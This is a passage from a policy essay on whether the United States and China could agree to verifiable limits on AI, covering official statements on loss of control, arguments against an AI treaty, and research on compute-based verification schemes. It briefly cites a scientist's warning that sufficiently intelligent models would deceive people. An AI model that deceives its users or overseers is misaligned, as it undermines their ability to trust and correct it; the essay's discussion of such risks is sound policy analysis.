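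At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese scientists have been blunter. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety association, warned that models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Yi Zeng, another leader of the association, told the Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

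These statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders know about the danger and will discuss it in public, but much weaker evidence that China would accept a limit. None of the officials offered to cap what Chinese companies may build, and several called for rules through the UN, where agreement would take years. American company leaders have given similar warnings while building larger models as fast as they could. The scientists go further, but it is unclear how much they influence Xi.

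Fear of losing control of AI reduces the temptation to cheat only if leaders fear their own systems. A government that trusts its own engineers but distrusts the other side's may conclude that it should build powerful AI first. A signal from Beijing would be more convincing if it had to give something up to send it, for example by publishing a threshold at which Chinese companies must stop training a model.

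McGuire also considers whether a disaster comparable to the Cuban missile crisis might change China's mind. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and a partial test ban within a year of that crisis. He opposes waiting for such a shock because it might be terrible. He also thinks that because China's leaders have never been through one, they are less cautious than Soviet leaders became.

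### Verifying a limit on AI

The R Street Institute welcomes talks with China but argues that the United States should sign nothing that limits AI. It cites the naval treaty, whose limits shaped British and American fleet planning for more than a decade, leaving both countries with the wrong navies for an unrestricted race when Japan announced its departure in 1934. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building one of the largest germ-warfare programmes in history while other parties complied. R Street thinks an AI treaty would invite both kinds of failure, because it is nearly impossible to measure a model's capability by counting its parameters, or weights, and a lawful research programme looks just like an unlawful one.

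The naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan left openly and gave two years' notice, so verification was not the problem. The United States had also built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, mainly because Congress would not pay for them. The biological example is much closer to AI, because the convention had no inspections and the materials for making weapons are also used in ordinary research.

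Verification means how one party can check whether another is complying. Researchers who study AI verification mostly accept that nobody can judge a model's capability from its size. They propose monitoring computing power instead, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. A handful of companies make these chips, and running so many in one place uses a great deal of electricity.

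Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early scheme for inspecting AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, which an inspector could retrieve later. The company would keep records of its training runs, and the inspector would check that the recorded runs had produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

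Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company used 1% of its registered chips for forbidden training, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But sampling would not find chips in a warehouse that was missing from the register, so Shavit's scheme depends on tracking the supply of chips.

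*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and measurements of energy use, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others need its permission to inspect data centres or chip factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. It adds that much of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

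This work answers R Street's claim that AI has nothing comparable to naval tonnage, at least for very large training runs, but not yet the claim that cheating would be easy. Companies already own millions of chips without such features, and smugglers have taken some of them to China. Each government would have to trust monitoring equipment in chips that the other side might have designed. The computing power needed for a given result also keeps falling, and Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that it had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden cluster could be one-eighth as large after two years and still train an equivalent model. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, which would be hard to hide, but 1,000 chips use about as much power as a large office building.

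It is also uncertain how China would treat inspectors. It tried to make on-site inspections under the test ban difficult. But it has accepted regular inspections of civilian chemical plants since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, as have the other major powers. The convention lets a state shield unrelated secrets from inspectors, and AI companies on both sides would demand something similar.

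Several of the forecasts above would hold without any of this. China's interest in keeping its leaders in charge of nuclear weapons does not depend on foreign inspectors, and no method in these papers could confirm that it had kept them in charge. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model and can test the published ones. For closed models, secret military systems and accidents inside laboratories, detection would depend on tools that do not exist or have had little testing.

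Forecasts about limits on training depend on those tools most. McGuire says that any agreement now would be "impossible to verify", but his plan assumes that a much stronger United States could detect cheating, which nobody has shown. R Street's case against signing would be much weaker if the tools worked. In the example with δ at 0.9, raising the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two would let a penalty of 1 deter a gain of up to 4.5. That exceeds the gain in either version of the wider American lead, so better detection alone could achieve what McGuire expects from a larger lead.
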